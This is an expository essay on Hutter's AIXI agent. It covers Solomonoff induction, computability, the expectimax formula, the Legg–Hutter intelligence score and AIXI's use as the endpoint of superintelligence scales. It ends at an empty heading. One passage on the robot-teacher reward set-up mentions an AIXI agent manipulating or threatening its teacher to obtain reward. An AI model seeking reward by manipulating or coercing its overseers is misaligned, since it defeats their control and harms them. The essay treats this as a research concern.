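# AIXI as a formal model of superintelligence, and whether its logical foundations are coherent

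## What ideas about prediction and computation does AIXI rest on?

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-making agent. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and at each step takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer can carry out this calculation in full, so researchers use AIXI as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats it as the upper bound of a formal measure of machine intelligence. Critics argue that its logical foundations are incoherent.

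Both the definition of AIXI and the objections to it draw on the theory of computation that Alan Turing founded in the 1930s and a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head does next. People usually care about such a simple device because of the Church–Turing thesis, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) describe in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. The thesis is, roughly, that for anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure, there is a Turing machine that can compute it too. This is not a theorem, since "fixed procedure" is an informal notion, but every serious attempt to make the notion exact has produced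 the same class of computations.

A Turing machine's rule table is a string of symbols, so another machine can take it as data. A universal Turing machine takes such a table and an input, and does whatever the machine with that table would do. An ordinary computer running a program is a familiar example. There are infinitely many universal machines, much as there are many programming languages, and the theory behind AIXI starts by choosing one, called the reference machine.

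Some computations never end. A program that searches for an odd perfect number will stop if such a number exists and run forever if it does not, and nobody knows which. The halting problem is to write a single program H that takes any program p and input x and correctly reports, in finite time, whether p halts on x.

No program H can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose H existed. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If H reports that p halts, D loops forever; if H reports that p runs forever, D halts. Now suppose we run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have reported that it halts, so D loops. If D loops, H must have reported that it runs forever, so D halts. Both cases are contradictory, and our only assumption was that H exists. Textbooks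 credit this result to Turing; *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects and examines many such attributions. The proof is called a diagonal argument because we can picture a table with programs down the side, their texts along the top, and entries recording whether each program halts on each text. D's behavior differs from that of every program in the table at the entry on the diagonal.

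A program can approximate some undecidable quantities. Let h(p) be 1 if the program p halts and 0 if it does not. A program can estimate h(p) by starting at 0, running p, and switching to 1 if p halts. The estimate never decreases and eventually settles on the right value. But if it is still 0 after a billion steps, there is no general way to tell whether it will change. A quantity that a program can approach from below in this way is called lower semicomputable.

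A program can estimate whether exactly one of two other programs halts by running both. It starts with "no", switches to "yes" when one stops, and switches back to "no" if the other stops too, so it settles on the truth after at most two changes. A quantity is limit computable if a program's estimates of it converge to the true value, even if they move both up and down along the way. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that this is the highest level that an ordinary Turing machine can approach. Anything beyond it requires some form of halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a program halts.

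### Simplicity as program length

Any finite run of observations has infinitely many possible continuations, so a predictor needs some preference among them. Solomonoff used the reference machine to give an exact form to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program on the reference machine that prints x and then halts. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One is all 9s, and "one thousand 9s in a row" describes it completely in about 25 characters. The other is random, and its shortest description is roughly the number itself.

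Kolmogorov complexity, K, is not computable. If it were, a program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program would need only a few thousand bits, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print.

Solomonoff's prior needs a slightly different machine, one that can go on producing output without end. A monotone machine reads its program from a one-way tape, writes to another one-way tape, and can never take back a symbol. Give it a random program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The universal prior M(x) is then the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program p of length ℓ(p) comes up with probability 2 to the power −ℓ(p), and so

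$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where U is the reference machine. The sum runs over minimal programs only: if the machine has already printed x after reading 101, then 1010 and 1011 do not count again. Every extra bit halves a program's share. No program that fits the data drops out for being long, though, and in this Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sees the principle of Epicurus that one should keep every explanation consistent with the evidence.

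M has one odd feature, which is that its values may not add up. Take a toy machine with just three programs:

- 0 prints 0s forever.
- 10 prints 1s forever.
- 11 prints a single 1 and then computes forever without printing anything more.

Coin tosses select these programs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The output begins with 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. It begins with 11 with probability 1/4 and never begins with 10, so the two possible continuations of "1" account for only half of its probability. The other 1/4 comes from the program that got stuck. In a probability measure, M(1) would have to equal M(10) + M(11), but in a semimeasure it only has to be at least as large as that sum.

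It is easy to define a version of M that excludes the stuck programs, and Leike describes one, along with another version that rescales the probabilities at every step. But no program can reliably tell the stuck programs from the slow ones, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. M itself is lower semicomputable, because a program can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight to a running total when it prints x. Rescaling at every step destroys that property and leaves a quantity that is only limit computable.

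*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a deeper motive for semimeasures, presenting them as an attempt to escape the diagonal argument. Suppose a machine could list all the computable functions on whole numbers that have a value everywhere, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and have a value everywhere, but it would differ from every function on the list. So no machine can list them. The argument fails if the list can include functions with gaps, because fₙ(n) may then have no value. Semimeasures are the probabilistic counterpart of functions with gaps. A machine can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and M is itself on the list. M also dominates the others, which means that for each semimeasure ν on the list there is a constant c > 0 such that M(x) ≥ c·ν(x) for every x. Equivalently, M can be written as a weighted average of the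 whole list, in which the weight of ν is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)). The list is M's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives non-zero weight.

### From the prior to a prediction

The probability of the next symbol is the probability of the data followed by that symbol, divided by the probability of the data alone. Suppose the house numbers on a street begin 1, 2, 3, and exactly two programs fit. One is 3 bits long and counts upwards. The other is 5 bits long and adds the last two numbers to get the next. (Real programs would be longer, and infinitely many others would fit too.) Their prior weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which sum to 5/32. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the short program a posterior weight of 0.8 and the long one 0.2, so the next house is number 4 with probability 0.8 and number 5 with probability 0.2. If it turns out to be 4, the longer program is ruled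 out and the shorter one has all the weight.

If a hypothesis is probabilistic, one multiplies its weight by the probability it assigned to the data and then rescales in the same way. This is ordinary Bayesian updating with an unusual prior.

As the computation proceeds, the estimates of both the numerator and the denominator in this division rise, so their ratio can go up or down. Leike and Hutter proved that the predictions are limit computable but not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg considers this a serious problem for the whole construction, because the escape from the diagonal argument works for M but not for the predictions, which were the purpose of the construction.

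What speaks for M is a convergence theorem that Solomonoff proved in 1978. Let μ be the true environment, a computable probability measure that generates the data. At each time t, take the squared difference between M's probability and the true probability for every possible next symbol, and add these up. Then sum over all times and average over the data that μ might produce:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\sum_{a}\big(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2$$

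up to a constant that depends on the reference machine. The left side is a sum over an infinite future and the right side is a fixed number, so the errors have to shrink towards zero. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the bound as O(K(μ)), the same for every prediction horizon.

The proof starts from the weight of μ in the weighted average, which is about 2^(−K(μ)). M(x) is therefore always at least about 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x), so the base-2 logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is at most about K(μ) for any data x. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each time step, and the expected squared error at each step is at most ln 2 times that step's term. M's total expected squared error over all time steps is therefore at most about K(μ) ln 2.

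Leike gives a more concrete bound for deterministic sequences. If a program of length ℓ bits generates the sequence, a predictor that always chooses the symbol to which M assigns the highest probability will make at most 2 ln 2 · ℓ mistakes, or about 1.4 per bit of the program. For a 1,000-bit program, that is at most about 1,400 mistakes in total. Although the mistakes are few, M's probability for the correct symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

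All this assumes that the truth lies in the hypothesis class. Bayesian updating only multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by some factor, so a weight of zero stays zero. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a reasoner who spreads belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens. The hypothesis that the proportion is exactly 100% is a single point on a continuum, so it starts with probability zero and still has probability zero after a million black ravens and no others. To rule this out, the prior must give some positive weight to the environment that the reasoner actually faces, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

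For M this means that the environment has to be computable, or nearly so. Leike shows that this requirement can be relaxed somewhat. A coin whose bias is an uncomputable number lies outside the class, and M's belief about its long-run frequency never becomes correct. M still predicts the tosses well, because some computable biases are arbitrarily close to the true one.

In a 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used another diagonal argument to show that no computable predictor can succeed on all computable sequences. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. M avoids this problem because it is uncomputable, and a sequence constructed in the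 same way from M's predictions is also uncomputable, so it is not one that M is meant to predict. This defence works as long as nothing in the environment depends on what M predicts.

An approximation to M can have a much weaker error guarantee than M itself. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose expected loss, on data generated by M, exceeds M's by at most η bits. They show that its total error in an environment μ can be of order K(μ) + η·2^(K(μ)), and that infinitely many environments attain this. If η is 0.001 and K(μ) is 30, the second term is about a million. Averaged over environments according to the prior, the extra error is only of order η. A near-ideal predictor may therefore do well on average but predict very badly in a complex environment, which has little weight in the prior.

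### From watching to acting

AIXI acts as well as predicts, so the theory uses the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes this set-up as a loop. In cycle k, the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb. The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Cycle k + 1 then begins. Rewards can be very sparse. A chess player, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

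AIXI uses the same universal prior, except that each hypothesis is now a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts as output. As before, a program's weight halves with each additional bit of length. AIXI uses these weights to calculate the expected reward of its possible courses of action.

Acting weakens the convergence theorem in one respect, because the data depend on the agent's choices. Leike shows that an agent with accurate beliefs about what it observes will correctly estimate the value of the policy it is following. It may remain wrong about actions it never tries.

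The loop also separates the agent from its environment. The agent sends actions, the environment returns percepts, and nothing else passes between them. The environment is a program, and the formalism does not give the agent a location, a body or a need for energy. This separation resembles Descartes' dualism, and an agent of this kind is called a dualistic agent.

### Four meanings of "incoherent"

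People call AIXI incoherent for different reasons, so an argument that answers one objection may not answer the others.

The most serious objection would be that AIXI's definition contains a contradiction, as the description of H does. Hutter holds that AIXI is "free of any internal contradictions" by construction.

A definition can also fail to pick out an object even when its parts are consistent. There is no largest whole number, for example, and "the shortest program" has no definite meaning until someone names the programming language. Hutter holds that choosing a reference machine, finite sets of actions and percepts, and a finite lifetime completely determines AIXI's actions. An uncomputable function can still be well defined. The halting function h(p), for instance, is either 0 or 1 for every program p, whether or not anyone can find out which.

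Other critics accept the definition as mathematics but object that it falsely assumes the agent is separate from its environment. Any machine someone builds will be part of its environment. It will take time to compute, it will run on hardware that can break, and it may share the world with other machines that try to predict it. Theorems about an agent that interacts with its environment only through a channel can be correct and still have little bearing on such a machine.

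The remaining objection is to the word "optimal". AIXI is the agent with the best weighted average performance across environments, and the choice of reference machine determines the weights. If another reference machine, just as legitimate, ranks a different agent first, then the standard of optimality is arbitrary, and AIXI is "the most intelligent agent" only by one of many possible measures.

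## What is AIXI, and how does it choose an action?

Hutter first described AIXI in a 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He wrote the name as AIξ, after his symbol for the universal prior, the Greek letter ξ (xi), and a footnote gave the pronunciation as "aixi". His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) develops the theory at length. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an undergraduate textbook he wrote with David Quarel and Elliot Catt, covers the progress of the intervening twenty years and includes algorithms that approximate AIXI.

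### Planning in a known environment

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) builds up to AIXI from an easier problem, in which the agent already knows its environment. Suppose the environment is a deterministic program and the agent will live for m cycles. A policy assigns an action to every possible history of actions and percepts. Because the environment has no randomness, each policy leads to exactly one sequence of events and so to one total reward. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, there are also finitely many policies over m cycles, so the agent can calculate the total reward for each and follow one with the highest total.

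The agent has to maximise its total reward, not just the next reward. In chess, where the only reward comes at the end of a game, an agent that looked only one move ahead would usually find no difference in reward between a good move and a blunder.

When the environment involves chance and the agent knows the probability distribution μ that governs it, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected total reward. Hutter calls this agent AIμ and claims no originality for it, since it is standard decision theory. He gets AIXI by replacing μ, which a real agent would not know, with the universal prior over environments.

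### The formula

In cycle k of a life of m cycles, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each a is an action, each o an observation and each r a reward. U is the reference machine, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

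The last sum runs over every program q that prints exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when it receives the actions a₁ to aₘ. The actions and percepts before cycle k have already occurred, and the rest are one possible future. Each program contributes 2^(−ℓ(q)), so the sum is the total prior weight of the programs that would produce both this past and this future. A program that gets even one past percept wrong contributes nothing. Hutter describes the agent as learning by eliminating programs that have become inconsistent with the history, and AIXI has no other way to learn.

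Bayesian updating would also divide by the total weight of all programs that fit the past. That total is the same whichever action comes next, so leaving it out does not change which action is best.

Every q is deterministic, but the sum over programs still includes random environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. Ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, are equivalent to 1,024 deterministic programs with equal weight, each with a different sequence of heads and tails written into it.

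The square bracket contains the total reward from cycle k to the end of the agent's life. It leaves out past rewards because no action can change them. Multiplying this total by the weight of the programs and summing over possible futures gives an expected reward, up to the constant that the formula omits.

The maxima and sums alternate because the agent's actions alternate with its percepts. The agent chooses each action by averaging over the percepts that might follow, and it learns which percept arrived before choosing the next action. Computer scientists call this expectimax planning. It resembles minimax, in which a chess program alternates between its own best move and the opponent's best reply, except that expectimax averages over possible percepts instead of assuming a best reply.

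The calculation starts at the end. For every history that could precede cycle m, find the action with the highest expected reward in that last cycle. Those values then make it possible to find the best action in cycle m − 1, and so on back to the present. If V(h) is the highest expected future reward after history h, then

$$V(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\big[r+V(hae)\big]\,\xi(e\mid h,a)$$

where e is the next percept and r is the reward it contains. The term ξ(e | h, a) is the share of the remaining programs, by weight, that print e after action a. V is zero once cycle m is over.

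The "arg" before the first maximum means that the formula returns the best action rather than its value. AIXI takes that action, receives a real percept, and repeats the calculation with a history one cycle longer.

The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of cycles. With two actions and three possible percepts, each cycle has six possible outcomes, so three cycles have 216. For an agent with something like a video camera, Hutter suggested a lifetime of about 2^32 cycles and about 2^65536 possible action-percept pairs. Such an agent would hardly ever be in the same situation twice. Many practical learning methods depend on returning to the same or similar states, but AIXI treats its entire history as its current state.

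### AIXI as the best policy for a mixture of environments

There is a shorter way to state the definition. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, start with a class 𝓜 of environments ν, each with a positive prior weight w(ν), and combine them into a single environment:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The expression ν(e₁:ₜ ‖ a₁:ₜ) is the probability that ν returns the percepts e₁ to eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₜ. AIXI is the optimal policy for ξ. One can picture ξ as a lottery that selects an environment before the first cycle, with probability w(ν), and never reveals the result. AIXI is the agent that would earn the most on average from this lottery. (Whether this makes it the best agent in any other sense is a separate question.)

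Hutter's 2000 paper contains a mixture of this kind that gives ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)). He shows that it agrees with the sum over programs up to a constant factor. The two versions can still lead to different actions when a decision is close, because a constant factor can change the relative weights of two environments.

AIXI can also choose a whole policy at once. In Hutter's other version of the formula, AIXI considers every policy consistent with its past actions, calculates the reward each would collect from each remaining program, and picks the policy with the highest weighted total. He proves that this gives the same actions as the alternating maxima and sums. The proof relies mainly on the fact that a policy contains a separate instruction for each percept that might arrive, and these instructions can be chosen independently. Choosing the best complete set of instructions is therefore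 the same as choosing the best action after each percept.

### Why the hypotheses take actions as inputs

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that pass actions and percepts to each other on two shared tapes. Each program in AIXI's prior is a hypothesis about the environment machine only. It takes the agent's actions as input and never assigns them a probability.

To plan, AIXI needs programs that take its actions as input and return percepts. When it compares two actions, Left and Right, it needs the percept each program would return after either one, including the action it rejects. A program that instead printed a complete history, including the actions, might describe a world in which the agent always presses Left, and give no percept for Right.

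A program also has to print each percept before it reads the next action, so a percept can depend only on earlier actions. Hutter calls machines that obey this rule chronological.

It follows that AIXI's own choices are not evidence about the world. Kim and Lee write the probability of a history as the product of two factors. The first is the probability that the agent's policy π chooses these actions, given the percepts, and the second is the probability that the environment ν returns these percepts, given the actions:

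$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t})=\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})\;\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The first factor in this product is the same for every environment, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, and the new weight of ν is proportional to w(ν)·ν(e₁:ₜ ‖ a₁:ₜ). Pressing Right cannot by itself make any environment more or less probable; only the percept that follows can. This is not true of joint AIXI, a variant that uses one prior to predict both its percepts and its own actions.

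### A choice between Left and Right

Suppose only two programs fit the agent's history. Environment A is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for Left and 0 for Right. Environment B is 5 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for Left and 3 for Right. These are the same lengths as in the house-number example, so the probabilities are again 0.8 and 0.2.

With one step remaining, Left gives a reward of 1 for certain. Right gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is 0.6 and AIXI chooses Left.

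With two steps left, the agent can use what it learns from the first. Left gives a reward of 1 in both environments, so the agent learns nothing from it. Its best final action is Left again, for a total of 2. If the agent tries Right first, the reward shows which environment it is in. In A it gets 0, switches to Left and gets 1. In B it gets 3, repeats Right and gets 3 more. The expected total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, so the two first actions tie.

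With three steps left, trying Right first gives a total reward of 2 in A and 9 in B, so the expected total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4. Starting with Left gives 1 on the first step and at most 2 from the last two, for a total of at most 3. AIXI now chooses Right, although Left still has the higher expected immediate reward.

| Steps left | Expected total, Left first | Expected total, Right first | AIXI's choice |
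|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Left |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 | Right |
| 10 | 12.8 | 13.2 | Right |

The three-step case also shows why the maxima and sums must alternate. If the agent had to fix all three actions in advance, its best plan would be Left every time, for a total of 3. If it knew from the start which environment it was in, it would expect 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2. The correct value, 3.4, lies between these because the agent starts without that knowledge but can respond to what it observes.

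AIXI tries Right because the information might lead to more reward later, and its formula gives no extra reward for exploring. Many other learning agents have a separate rule for exploration. For example, AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduce in the same paper, chooses a random action with a small fixed probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

AIXI may therefore never explore an action it considers unpromising. If B has probability w and n steps are left, trying Right is worthwhile only if w is greater than 1/(2n + 1). If B were 13 bits long instead of 5, its probability would be 1/1025, and AIXI would try Right only with more than 512 steps left. An agent with a lifetime of 500 steps would always choose Left, even if B were the true environment. It would keep receiving the reward of 1 it expected and never learn that Right gives 3.

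### Ties and horizons

With two steps left, several actions tie for the maximum, so the maximum does not determine which one AIXI takes. Hutter suggests choosing the first of them in dictionary order, only to make the definition exact. The choice matters little in the example above because the agent is almost at the end of its lifetime.

Ties can matter much more if the agent always plans a fixed number of steps ahead, so that its horizon moves forward with it. Suppose an agent lives for a thousand steps but plans only two steps ahead each time. It faces the same tie in its first cycle, and if its rule favors Left, it learns nothing and faces the tie again in every later cycle. In environment B it would collect 1,000 over its life. An agent whose rule favored Right would discover the higher reward immediately and collect 3,000.

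Ties also make AIXI harder to compute. An approximation may show that two expected values are very close without ever showing whether they are equal. In the LessWrong discussion *new intro textbook on aixi*, a commenter notes that ties make comparing the expected values of different outcomes harder than calculating predictions. Kim and Lee let AIQI break ties at random instead of using the dictionary rule, because their method for letting it reason about its own future behavior requires this.

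Hutter considered the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI's definition, and expected the choice of reference machine to make only a slight difference. The simplest horizon is a fixed lifetime m. Kim and Lee instead use discounting, so that a reward k steps in the future counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, for some γ between 0 and 1. The agent then needs no fixed lifetime, but γ determines how far ahead it effectively looks. If γ is 0.99, rewards after the first 459 steps make up less than 1% of the largest possible return. In the Left/Right example with no final step, Left and Right tie when γ is 1/2, and AIXI explores when γ is higher.

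### What the definition takes for granted

Hutter assumes finite sets of actions and percepts, bounded and nonnegative rewards, and a finite horizon. Some of these conditions ensure that the maxima and averages exist. For example, if there were an action for every positive whole number n, and action n gave a reward of 1 − 1/n, each action would be worse than the next and none would be best. Hutter notes that many of the theorems still hold under weaker conditions. The later objections depend more on assumptions about the agent's relation to the world.

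AIXI has unlimited computation. It takes account of every program, including those that run for an enormous time or never finish, and it loses no cycles or reward while it computes, because the environment stays paused until it acts. Hutter assumes this to separate the problem of defining intelligent behavior from the problem of computing it. He argues that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial but would not tell anyone how to drive a car, because nobody has stated exactly what that problem is. He offers AIXI as an exact statement of the general problem of behaving intelligently.

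AIXI tries to maximise the sum of a fixed reward signal, whatever the source of the rewards. Hutter expected people to supply them, so that they could decide what counts as good. He imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain, whose reward combines its battery level, the condition of its body and a teacher's approval. The formula does not distinguish between earning the teacher's approval and obtaining the same reward in some other way. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the possible behaviours to study before releasing such a robot.

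The boundary between agent and environment is also fixed. In the two-machine model, each machine has a private work tape that the other cannot read or change. No program in the prior can describe an event that alters how AIXI calculates. AIXI also maximizes over actions at every future cycle, so it plans as though it will still be there at each one, choosing by the same rule.

The last assumption is that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. Suppose the agent in the Left/Right example considered only A and B, pressed Right and received 5. This would eliminate both programs, so every sum in the formula would be zero and all actions would tie. AIXI can never run out of programs, because for any finite history some program has that history written into it. But if the true environment is outside the class, a program that fits the past may still predict the future poorly. Hutter considers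 it a mild restriction to require that the environment be computable, since he thinks modern physics gives strong evidence that the relevant aspects of the real world are computable. But the requirement excludes some environments that are easy to describe, such as a game against a second AIXI. The environment would have to produce the opponent's moves, which no program can calculate exactly in general.

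## Why is AIXI used as a model of superintelligence?

Calling AIXI the most intelligent agent requires a measure of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what the definitions had in common. They settled on an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Researchers now call their formula for this ability the Legg–Hutter score, and AIXI has the highest possible score.

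### The Legg–Hutter score

The score of an agent with policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

where V is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of that environment. The set E contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent scores well by collecting a lot of reward in many environments, especially simple ones.

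The cap on total reward replaces discounting. Any fixed discount factor limits how far ahead an agent effectively plans, and there is always some task that needs a longer horizon. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single definition that didn't depend on the choice of discount factor.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because intelligence tests already reward the simplest explanation. For example, the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10.

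They also describe a game that shows why the score averages over environments. Twenty $10 notes lie on a table. In each round, the player keeps one note by saying "Yes" or loses it by saying "No", but a player who says "Yes" in round 13 gets shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice that "Yes" wins the money might say "No" in that round and survive. That player does better than an intelligent one in this game, but would do worse in most others.

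Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives little weight to narrow skill. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else, so they rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

### Why AIXI comes first

The earlier example with the actions Left and Right can serve as a miniature version of the score. Left always pays 1, while Right pays 0 in environment A (probability 0.8) and 3 in environment B (probability 0.2). With three steps to go, three possible policies earn the following totals. (Dividing every reward by 9 would bring the totals under the cap without changing the ranking.)

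| Policy | Total in A | Total in B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Always Right | 0 | 9 | 1.8 |
| AIXI: Right first, then whichever action pays more | 2 | 9 | 3.4 |

AIXI wins on the weighted average, although Always Left beats it in A. The same happens with any number of environments. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proves that a policy's expected reward in a mixture of environments equals the weighted average of its expected rewards in each:

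$$V_\xi^\pi=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes the left side. If the weights are those of the Legg–Hutter score, the right side is that score, so no policy can score higher than AIXI. The weights must match exactly, because an AIXI built on one reference machine does not necessarily get the highest score when the score is built on another.

This makes AIXI's first place much less surprising. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's first place is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent. The case for AIXI depends on whether the score is a good measure of intelligence, and the main evidence for that is that the score fits the informal definitions and ranks simple agents sensibly.

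### The original optimality claims

The most basic claim, just proved, is that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior. This does not imply that AIXI gets the highest reward in any particular environment.

Hutter also proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, because every environment has a positive weight, but AIXI's average is already the highest possible.

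Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. In the table, Always Right fails it, since AIXI earns as much in B and more in A. Always Left passes despite its lower average, because an agent can earn 3 in A only by pressing Left every time, and then it never finds out whether it is in B. Hutter treats Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent and adds a stronger result about trade-offs. If another policy does worse than AIXI in just one environment, its gain in any other environment is at most that loss multiplied by the ratio of the two environments' weights. If the second environment is 10 bits more complex, the gain can be up to 1,024 times the loss.

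The most ambitious claim is about policies that learn well enough for their average reward per cycle to approach that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Hutter calls such policies self-optimizing. He proves that if some policy is self-optimizing in every environment of a class, then the best policy for a mixture of the environments in that class is too.

The proof uses each policy's shortfall, which is how much less it earns per cycle than the fully informed agent. Let p be a policy whose shortfall shrinks to zero in every environment as the lifetime grows. The best policy for the mixture has a weighted average shortfall no larger than p's. No shortfall can be negative, so in a single environment of weight w, the best policy's shortfall is at most p's average shortfall divided by w. Since w stays fixed while p's average shortfall goes to zero, this bound goes to zero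 too. Convergence may take a very long time, though, because if w is 2^(−100), the bound is about 10^30 times p's average shortfall.

The theorem applies, for example, to ergodic Markov decision processes, which are roughly environments where only the current state matters and the agent can recover from any mistake, but not to the class of all computable environments. Suppose that in one environment, pressing Left first gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle and pressing Right first gives 0 forever, and that in another the rewards are reversed. Whatever an agent does first, it fails permanently in one of them. Both are computable, so AIXI's hypothesis class contains both.

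Legg and Hutter state the result more broadly, writing that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can. But the theorem's condition applies to a whole class of environments, not to each one separately, and in 2012 Hutter claimed this convergence only for "a variant" of AIXI. Later work on badly chosen reference machines further weakens the optimality claims.

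### The endpoint of a continuum

Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 and has since revised it. Legg and Hutter are among its authors. Its subject is how AI might develop after reaching human level, and it uses the Legg–Hutter score to describe a continuum with three landmarks:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly the ability of a median human on most cognitive tasks.
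- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. As an illustration, the authors imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.
- Universal AI, which they define as AIXI, is the endpoint.

Nobody can calculate these scores, and the paper does not use the measure literally. It uses the measure to justify treating intelligence as a matter of degree, so that it needs no exact threshold for AGI or ASI. Computable algorithms can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for even linear improvements.

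AIXI is also used to derive limits on superintelligence. The best-known limit is on data efficiency. Averaged over all computable environments, no predictor makes smaller total errors than Solomonoff induction, which AIXI uses to learn, so a superintelligence could not learn from arbitrarily little data.

We may learn little about what is achievable in practice from theoretical limits of this kind. For instance, provably perfect chess requires a search too large for any foreseeable computer, so a superintelligence will not play it. But chess programs already play extremely well with far less computation. Ruling out a practical achievement would require showing that even good approximations are infeasible, and there is much less theory about that.

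*From AGI to ASI* concedes several shortcomings of AIXI. It is incomputable, and turning the theory into practical algorithms has proved difficult. AIXI is also outside its own hypothesis class, so it cannot consider itself part of the environment or reason about other AIXI agents there, though the paper says that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses both limitations. The paper also acknowledges that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours, and that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

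These concessions do not contradict the claim that AIXI is optimal across all physically possible environments. That claim assumes that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. If so, AIXI could not exist in any of the environments where it is claimed to be optimal.

### A learning algorithm, not a trained model

AIXI starts with no knowledge of language, physics or people. Hutter compares an AIXI robot to a newborn animal and expects that without a teacher it would run out of battery. An AIXI with an empty history would therefore do much worse than a current language model at answering questions. This doesn't count against placing AIXI at the top of the scale, because AIXI and a language model are different kinds of thing.

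*From AGI to ASI* points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model architecture and training method together. The comparison should use average reward over a whole lifetime, including the early period of learning. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one must first give AIXI the model's training data as part of its history.

Even then, a large neural network might beat AIXI on a particular benchmark if its built-in assumptions suit that benchmark better than a general preference for short programs. But as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones, weighted by simplicity, AIXI must eventually do better. This guarantee covers performance across the whole set, so a loss on one benchmark would not refute it.

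### Would such an agent be solipsistic?

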